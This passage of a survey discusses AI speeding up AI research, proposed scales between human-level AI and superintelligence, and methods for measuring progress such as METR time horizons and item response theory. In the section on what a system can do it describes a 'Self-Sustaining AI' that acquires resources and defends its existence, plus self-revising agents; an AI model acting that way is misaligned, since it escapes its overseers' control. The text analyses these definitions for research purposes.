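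Epoch AI's test did show a gap, but the standard was demanding because it compared AI with human methods that had already succeeded. Most ideas fail, and contributors to the language-model contest said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. AI has also produced original mathematical proofs, so a general inability to invent is implausible. However, a proof checker can settle whether a mathematical idea works, whereas a small gain in training may be due to chance.

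AI could keep improving AI for some time without major inventions. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up. These models do that kind of work well. In Burtsev's terms, invention matters most when gains from the existing paradigm begin to run out.

### Why are the laboratories getting faster?

The strongest evidence from inside a company is METR's investigation of Anthropic, mentioned at the start. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls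 to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion.

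In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the company as a whole may not speed up as much as its employees do. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and coding agents were too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic might have made the same change in training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The public scores are consistent with both this explanation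 and METR's estimate, but METR also saw internal data that these critics did not, so their explanation doesn't refute its estimate.

OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

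This is poor evidence for a loop of AI improving AI, because OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI fixed a problem with large training runs and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The measurement may also be flawed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do.

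### Evidence of a self-sustaining loop

AI can double the speed of human researchers once without starting a self-sustaining loop. The loop continues only if the faster research produces AI that speeds up the next round enough to offset the growing difficulty. Jaffe and Sherburn cite an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by about 17% to sustain the loop. The reported benefits from AI came to about 9%, so the loop would fade.

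That estimate left out the effect of choosing better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own results, the loop became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went on people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that progress on single-chip tasks carries over to the largest training projects.

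A company could test for a loop directly. It would set up two research teams with equal staff, chips and data, and give one of them a model that is 10% better at research. Each team would build a successor and use it to build the next. If development is fast enough for each generation to multiply the lead by R, the results might look like this:

| | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial lead | 10% | 10% |
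| After one generation | 8% | 12% |
| After two | 6.4% | 14.4% |
| After three | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The better model helps in both columns, and both teams may be making rapid progress, but only in the second column does the model's advantage carry over to the next generation. Running the experiment at full scale would be extremely expensive, but a company could try it with small models or search its records for generations in which staff and computing power changed little.

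Another informative result would be progress that held up for several generations after human researchers moved to other work, with models helping to build systems better than themselves. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later training of Luna, a smaller model, from a fairly vague prompt. This shows considerable autonomy, but training a weaker model doesn't show that a model can build one better than itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

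Full automation is a different threshold from R = 1, however. People could remain in a loop with R above 1, for example by approving experiments quickly enough to keep most of the benefit. A laboratory with no people could also have an R below 1, if each improvement made the next one so much harder to find that the new AI researchers couldn't make up for it.

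## What levels lie between today's systems and superintelligence?

Researchers have proposed several thresholds between today's AI and superintelligence, including full automation of AI research. Other proposals rank a system by how many people it outperforms, how large a group it can beat, or how well it maintains and improves itself. Only some of them require agency or self-improvement, so a system can rank high on one scale and low on another.

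### Compared with individuals

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) ranks systems by the share of people they outperform. It uses the same levels for narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
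| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

From Level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

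A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional. Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks that counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. The choice can greatly change a system's level. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 30th on the rest. It is Exceptional if "most" means at least 60% of tasks, but only Emerging, three levels lower, if it means at least 90%.

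Percentiles also can't measure progress beyond the best individual. If a million people practise a skill, about 10,000 of them beat a system at the 99th percentile. Nobody beats a system at Level 5, but a system slightly better than the world champion gets the same Level 5 as one that is vastly better.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from performance. It has six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent (fully autonomous AI). Greater capability makes the higher levels practical, but designers and users choose the level. A superhuman system that worked only on request would keep its performance level, so a superintelligence need not be an agent.

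### Compared with groups

Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with the median person, but ASI with very large teams of experts. If such a team has 20,000 experts working for ten years, an ASI has to surpass their 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no machine could ever pass the test. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs equally well with or without a large group of human helpers. They rejected it partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though someone would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

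They describe the systems between AGI and ASI as performing at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks. They draw no finer distinctions because they treat intelligence as a continuum. Its upper end is AIXI, the theoretical limit described earlier.

The two DeepMind definitions of ASI differ greatly. A machine that slightly outperformed every individual at every task would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, but it might do far worse than a research institute. The meaning of "AGI" varies as much. *Keep the Future Human* requires "full" AGI to match top experts, with a tier below it for average human performance and a tier above it for superintelligence, which outperforms humanity's collective expertise.

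A company might pass the group test by running many fast copies of a system that is only as good as one expert. If 40,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as an expert and cooperated as well as people do, they could outperform the 20,000 experts in a tenth of the time.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

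A system working at 10,000 times human speed would do four years of work on a doctoral thesis in about three and a half hours. But a laboratory test that takes a day would still take a day, long enough for the system to do 27 years of human work, so speed helps most where thinking takes up most of the time. Adding workers helps most when a problem divides into parts. A thousand translators can translate a thousand books at once, but extra workers can't speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

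Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee would not produce a theory of gravity even with more time or more chimpanzees to work with. People may likewise lack some mental abilities. Bostrom suggests that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that the other two forms could not solve directly, but that any of the three could eventually build the others.

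Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, freedom to move between computers, exact copying, and rapid sharing of experience. These advantages cover Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence well. None is plainly a better way of thinking, so they offer little evidence that his third form, quality superintelligence, is a separate level.

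### Deutsch's objection

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch denies that there is a level of intelligence qualitatively above the human one. He argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. His argument relies on the universality of computers, meaning that any Turing-complete machine with enough time and memory can compute whatever another can. If thinking is computation, a person with enough time and paper can follow any chain of reasoning that a machine can. A superintelligence could still be faster and remember more, but people could use machines to make up both differences. For Deutsch, claiming that some minds could understand things people never could, even with such help, amounts to claiming that the world can't be fully explained.

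This view also allows few, if any, levels below the human one. As in Ruthenis's all-or-nothing theory, a system either has the key ability, here creating new explanations without limit, or it doesn't. Percentile scores would then measure how useful a machine is, but not whether it has reached the only important threshold.

One reply is that a large enough difference in speed can matter as much as a difference in kind. If a model needs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce a word, a person doing them with a pencil, at ten seconds each, would need more than 300,000 years to produce one word. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues more generally that how quickly the computing resources needed for a task grow with its size can matter philosophically, even when the task is computable.

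Universality also concerns running a program, which is different from understanding it. The person in Searle's Chinese room follows every step but understands no Chinese. Deutsch can answer that a good explanation comes in parts that people can learn, as students learn quantum mechanics. This is convincing for the theories people have found, but those may be a biased sample of the explanations that exist, because people found them.

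Two minds with equal speed and memory can also use different methods. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while repeatedly merging sorted lists takes about 20 million. Deutsch could count the better method as knowledge, which a person can acquire. That works for sorting, because anyone can learn the procedure, but it is less clear that it works for whatever process in the brain suggests promising ideas, because people can't replace that process at will. If a machine had a much better process for suggesting ideas, calling the difference "speed" would be technically defensible but would hide its cause.

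The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Bostrom's quality level than for the performance scales. Genewein and colleagues count time as part of the test, so machines that were only faster and more numerous than humans could still count as ASI. Deutsch could accept that such machines are possible and still hold that humans could eventually understand their ideas.

### What the system can do

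Some proposals define thresholds by what a system can do in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI and note that some can arrive before AGI and others after it.

- Self-Sustaining AI can operate indefinitely without people, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI can carry out the whole of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems.
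- Replacement AI does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, physical tasks included, so that human labour has no economic value.

An AI could reach these levels in different orders. A program that earned money online and rented its own servers might sustain itself while being poor at most other things. A Recursive AI might be unable to judge a piece of music, a skill included in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test. Conversely, most well-educated adults could not run an AI laboratory, so an AGI that matched them might not be recursive. A superintelligence without robots might not be a Replacement AI because it couldn't repair a roof.

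Forecasters who expect AI research to drive the next steps have divided that one route into finer stages. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses five milestones to forecast AI progress. The table gives the first two in the group's 2026 wording.

| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
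| Superhuman AI Researcher | the company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

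Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set the coding condition in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set the condition for a Superhuman AI Researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Asking which staff a company would give up is more practical than listing every research task, but it sets a lower bar than full automation. Suppose the best human researchers alone would make one unit of progress a month, the AI alone five, and both together seven. The company would rather keep the AI than the people, so the AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher, even though the people still add two units. The 2025 version said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would make all human researchers obsolete.

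The conditions based on leads can distinguish a slightly superhuman system from a vastly superhuman one, which percentiles can't do. However, they need a scale with equal units, such as chess ratings. If the median chess professional were rated 2,450 and the champion 2,850, the threshold would be 3,650. Nobody has a comparable scale for managing a hospital or writing a novel. The AI Futures Project also calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so the last two milestones are much less certain than the first two.

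### Chojecki's Autonomous AI Scale

Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives more weight to agency and self-improvement than other proposals do. It is named after Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Its levels run from fixed office automation (AAI-0) through tool-using language models (AAI-1), self-improving AI (AAI-2), "baby AGI" (AAI-3) and full AGI (AAI-4) to superintelligence (AAI-5). A system is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes. The three right-hand columns give the default minimum scores.

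| Axis | What it measures | Weight | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | actions without interruption, up to a cap | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | share of task families done well enough | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | retention over days, and retrieval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
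| Tool economy | range of tools it can use as they change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-revision | gains from changes it makes to itself | 1.5 | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sociality | gain from splitting work among several agents | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | reliable and safe physical action | 0.5 | optional | optional | optional |
| World-model fidelity | accuracy of its stated probabilities | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
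| Economic throughput | acceptable tasks per dollar | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A weighted geometric mean combines the scores into one index:

index = (product of each score raised to the power of its weight)^(1 ÷ total weight)

The weights add up to 10. Halving the score on an ordinary axis therefore lowers the index by about 7%, while halving self-revision lowers it by about 10%. A zero on any axis in the index makes the index zero.

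Chojecki gives credit for self-revision only when a comparison shows that the revision helped. In one example, an agent builds itself a new search index, and its retrieval score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so Chojecki credits the revision with only 0.04. That gain then counts in proportion to how much of the proposing, implementing and checking the agent did itself.

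The self-improvement coefficient, κ, measures how efficiently the index rises:

κ = change in the index ÷ resources used

The resources include computing time, paid services and operators' time, converted into one unit. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while the agent uses four units, κ is 0.03/4, or 0.0075. Dividing by resources stops a company from making a system look better at improving itself by spending more on it.

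Two further tests check whether a system can maintain itself and extend its abilities. To pass the maintenance test for AAI-2, it must keep at least 80% of its starting index for seven days without human repairs while websites and software libraries change. To pass the expansion test, it must find and install a new kind of tool and get significantly better at tasks that need it. The gain must disappear when testers disable the tool, which shows that the tool caused it.

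The gates combine all these measures:

- AAI-2 requires κ above zero for at least seven days in one domain, some self-revision, and the maintenance test.
- AAI-3 requires κ above a chosen threshold in several domains, memory of a project over at least 30 days, and the expansion test.
- AAI-4 requires professional-level performance in every task family at a cost that competes with expert teams. The system must also sustain κ across domains and keep passing both tests.

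A system that never revises itself can't get beyond AAI-1, however well it reasons. Chojecki defends this by distinguishing what a system can think from what it can reliably do, and recommends reporting Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive profile alongside the scale. The gates are a sensible way to decide how much work to hand over to a machine for a month, but they are less convincing as a definition of AGI. Lasting learning is plausibly part of general intelligence, but sustained improvement at a minimum rate is a much stronger requirement. A skilled surgeon who has stopped improving is still generally intelligent.

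### Problems with the scale

Chojecki presents no results from real systems. The only table of scores comes from a simulation with invented numbers, and the proposed set of tests exists only as a description. The simulated scores also conflict with the formula. The tool-using language model has 0.00 for self-revision, so its index should be zero, but the table gives 0.40. Even if the self-revision score was rounded down from just under 0.005, the formula gives only about 0.2. Both the 0.40 and the self-improving system's 0.47 are plain averages of the nine scores shown for each system. AAI-0 and AAI-1 both specify zero self-revision, so under the formula every system at those levels has an index of zero, and the index can't be used to distinguish a simple office script from a capable AI agent.

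The thresholds are also hand-picked. Chojecki gives no evidence that 0.7 for planning marks a real change in ability while 0.65 doesn't, and leaves evaluators to set the κ threshold. Evaluators also choose the baseline that counts as zero on each axis, which Chojecki suggests could be a well-tuned language model. Suppose the baseline is 50, the target is 90 and a system gets 60. Its axis score is (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.25. If evaluators later raise the baseline to 60 because ordinary models have improved, the same system scores 0 on that axis and therefore 0 overall.

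Chojecki also offers a theorem that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5 after using a finite amount of resources. He assumes that every axis below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate. For example, a planning score that gains at least 0.01 per unit of resources needs at most 20 units to rise from 0.7 to 0.9. He also assumes that the system's margin over human experts keeps growing until it is large enough. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but whether real systems would keep improving like this is disputed, as the section on recursive improvement explained.

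Another assumption can't hold as written because it requires κ to keep rising at some minimum rate however many resources the system has used, and κ can't exceed 1. If κ started at 0.6 and rose by at least 0.01 per unit of resources, it would pass 1 after 40 units. Restricting the assumption to a range below the maximum would remove the contradiction, but the theorem would still assume the sustained improvement that makes superintelligence likely.

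### One system on three scales

Claude Fable 5.2, as Anthropic released it in November 2026, shows how differently the scales can rate the same system. Nobody has published an official rating for it on any of the three scales below, so these placements are judgements based on the definitions.

| Scale | Placement | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Level 1, Emerging AGI, close to Level 2 | uneven performance across tasks |
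| AI Futures milestones | below Superhuman AI Researcher | choosing research directions |
| Autonomous AI Scale | AAI-1 | no lasting revision of itself |

It is rated Level 1 because of the tasks it does less well. It answers very hard academic questions well but falls short of professionals on most freelance projects. Level 2, Competent AGI, requires doing most tasks at least as well as the median skilled person. Genewein and colleagues, who define AGI as that level, judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Someone who counted mostly short, self-contained tasks could reasonably choose Level 2 or higher.

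Morris and colleagues also put the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1. Models have since gone from unreliable arithmetic to proofs of open conjectures, so the unchanged rating reflects that progress poorly. It is also hard to reconcile with a comment by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, published with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Both judgements could be right if a few missing abilities keep a very strong system below the median on many tasks.

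Recent gains count for more on the AI Futures milestones, which concentrate on coding and research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In the versions of their model that fit METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, the typical system of September 2026 chose and interpreted experiments about as well as a median researcher, while a Superhuman AI Researcher must do so as well as the best.

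OpenAI's systems seem to be at a similar stage. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's coding agents put in 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but they rarely did high-level planning. These systems also fall short of Recursive AI, which needs no human input.

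On Chojecki's scale, the released model stays at AAI-1 because its weights are fixed and it doesn't routinely rewrite its own software. If a company put the same model into a self-editing harness like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the whole system might reach AAI-2, provided it also met the other thresholds and passed the week-long maintenance test. The model itself would be no better at mathematics or medicine.

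Different improvements would therefore raise the system on different scales. Better performance on whole jobs would move it to Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, better research judgement would bring it closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and lasting self-revision could take it to AAI-2 on Chojecki's scale. A frozen successor that beat every expert at every cognitive task would count as an ASI for Morris and colleagues and would pass the AI Futures Project's expert-dominating milestone, but it would remain at AAI-1 because it could not make lasting revisions to itself.

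## How to measure progress towards and beyond human level

Placing a system on any of these scales requires measuring what it can do. The most familiar method compares its test scores with people's, but this stops being informative once the system outscores everyone in the sample. Evaluators can also use tests of increasing difficulty to place systems on a common scale, compare the length of the tasks they can finish, or have them compete against each other.

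### Human percentiles

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues propose has three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each of the ten faculties.
2. Give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. The sample is limited to adults with a secondary education because real work relies on knowledge that most people acquire at school and afterwards. Giving the system and the people the same tools doesn't solve every problem of fairness. If both can search the internet, a question about a historical event tests their searching much more than their memory.

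Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one in 11 would. A system that passes this test is more consistently capable than most of the people it is compared with, so even one that fails may have a profile much like an ordinary person's.

The size of the human sample limits how well evaluators can measure performance at the top of the scale. If a system beats all 1,000 people tested, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of comparable adults would beat it. In a population of 200 million adults, that could still be almost 600,000 people. Even a much better version of the system would get the same 100% score. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a score at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny.

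### Tests and models on one line

Item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers, doesn't have this ceiling. It gives each test a difficulty, b, and each candidate an ability, θ, on the same line:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a measures how sharply the test separates strong candidates from weak ones. A candidate whose ability equals the test's difficulty succeeds half the time. The invented scores below use a = 1 and set the easy test's difficulty at 0.

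| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| B | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 3 |

Model A is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the hard test must have a difficulty of 2. This places C three units above B, although they never took the same test, and predicts that C would score 95% on the easy test. The scale doesn't require human scores, so it can continue past the best person as long as someone keeps writing harder tests.

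The Epoch Capabilities Index treats each benchmark as a single test and estimates its difficulty from the scores of many models. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

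A high position on the index doesn't guarantee good office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

It is also unclear how much improvement a point represents. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. The apparently equal units of item response theory come from the choice of formula. Writing A for e^θ and D for e^b turns the formula with a = 1 into A ÷ (A + D), which predicts exactly the same test scores. If a series of models gains one unit of θ a year, its ability grows by a constant amount on the θ scale but multiplies by about 2.7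 each year on the A scale, and the test scores can't show which description is right.

Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. The Indian Express reported that METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The estimate shows scores rising faster over time on that scale, but the same scores could lie on a straight line on a compressed scale.

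The estimates are also fragile near a perfect score. With a = 1, a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 units of ability, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A few errors in the answer key could therefore outweigh a real difference between models. A score of 100% sets no upper limit on ability.

### Rating what a task demands

A single difficulty figure doesn't explain why a task is hard. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, therefore rated each test question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge it demands. A language model followed written guidelines to assign the ratings, which run from 0 to 5 or more. A tested model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to half.

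These profiles can help explain why a model fails a task. If a model is at level 4 in reasoning but level 2 in chemistry, and a task demands level 3 in both, chemistry is the likely problem. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict success on individual questions. For unfamiliar tasks, their predictions were better than those of methods that worked directly from the text. The levels also stay fixed when new models appear. But they have a ceiling, and it may be difficult for raters to recognise what a task demands if no person can do it.

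A curve of success against difficulty can also show how predictable a system is. Dhar and colleagues define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes around their average difficulty. Their formula gives these results for three invented systems:

| System | What it can do | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 0.31 |
| B | half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 0.15 |
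| C | everything up to difficulty 10, nothing harder | 0.11 |

A and B have the same total success, but A's failures are easier to foresee, which is a sensible reason to rate it higher. It makes much less sense that C, which can do everything A and B can do and more, gets the lowest score because its successes cover a wider range. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems with about the same total success.

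### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI systems by how long people need to do the tasks that the systems can do. Each description covers most tasks of a given length, in any field. In AISafety.info's examples, a "1-second AGI" can recognise objects and answer trivia questions, and a "1-month AGI" can develop new apps and review scientific papers.

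METR turned a narrower version into a measurement. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for the tasks that it completes half the time. The method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software.
2. Time skilled people on them.
3. Run each model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
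4. Fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

METR's method is close to item response theory, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. Because every task is measured by how long it takes a person, METR could combine three quite different sets of tasks. One set consisted of 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

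Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on about half of tasks that long, so it can't be relied on to complete them. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. An employer who needs 99% reliability could use it only for tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

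The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, although a language model estimated the human times.

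Long tasks are especially hard to calibrate because timing people on them is slow and expensive. In January, METR (2026) was using 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, the results give very little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. By April, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cited an estimate of 12 hours for this length, with an interval from five to 66 hours.

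The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses differences that METR itself listed in 2025: software could score every task, no task involved working with other agents, and few tasks penalized mistakes. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

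Data from inside a laboratory suggest much shorter horizons. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on real research tasks rose as follows:

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style curve fitted to the October figures crosses 50% success at a task length of a little over two hours. Naam criticizes the forecasts because of gaps like this one, but part of the gap may come from how the hours are counted. A researcher who knows the company's code may need two hours for a job that would take a skilled outsider a day. Agents were clearly improving on the messier work too, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

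### Extending the trend

The table extends METR's trend from 27 hours at a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. This is original arithmetic, not a METR forecast.

| Target | Hours of human work | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person for a month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 |
| One person for a year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million | 22.8 | 82 |

The first row shows how quickly such projections go out of date. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that METR's trend implied a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The newer figures would move that milestone to the second half of 2027.

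The projected date for a work-year horizon depends more on the doubling time than on today's horizon. If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by about four months. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the wait grows from 22 months to 43. Year-long work also involves changing priorities, colleagues who disagree, and other difficulties that METR's tasks mostly leave out.

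The last row is not a valid forecast of superintelligence because it treats the work of 10,000 people over ten years as a single task lasting 200 million hours. People working in parallel bring different knowledge, run experiments at the same time and correct each other. No one has measured a model against an individual on a 200-million-hour task. The arithmetic also implies that models would match a team of 20,000 only 3.6 months after matching a team of 10,000, whatever the problem. A better description would give project length and team size separately.

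### Measurement without a human reference

Contests can rank systems that are all better than people, so ratings can keep rising long after humans can no longer compete. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. If one program leads a second by 400 points and the second leads a third by 400, the first should score 99% against the third.

Ratings work only if players can be ranked on a single scale, which isn't always possible. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost easily to amateurs, whom KataGo can beat. No set of ratings can describe all three results. Outside games, someone also has to decide who won, and a person judging two business plans may be unable to tell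 the better one from the more persuasive one.

Problems with checkable solutions do not require an opponent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, but a computer can check the proof line by line.

Solving an open problem shows that a system can do something no person had done. It doesn't measure how far beyond people the system is, because an unsolved problem has no human completion time. The length of the proof doesn't measure this either, since Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 without changing the theorem. Each problem can be used as a test only once, because later models can read the solution. Problems whose solutions can be checked exactly are also not representative of what people want intelligence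 for. Tasks such as designing a cheaper chip or a faster algorithm allow finer comparisons, because results can keep improving after they pass the human record.

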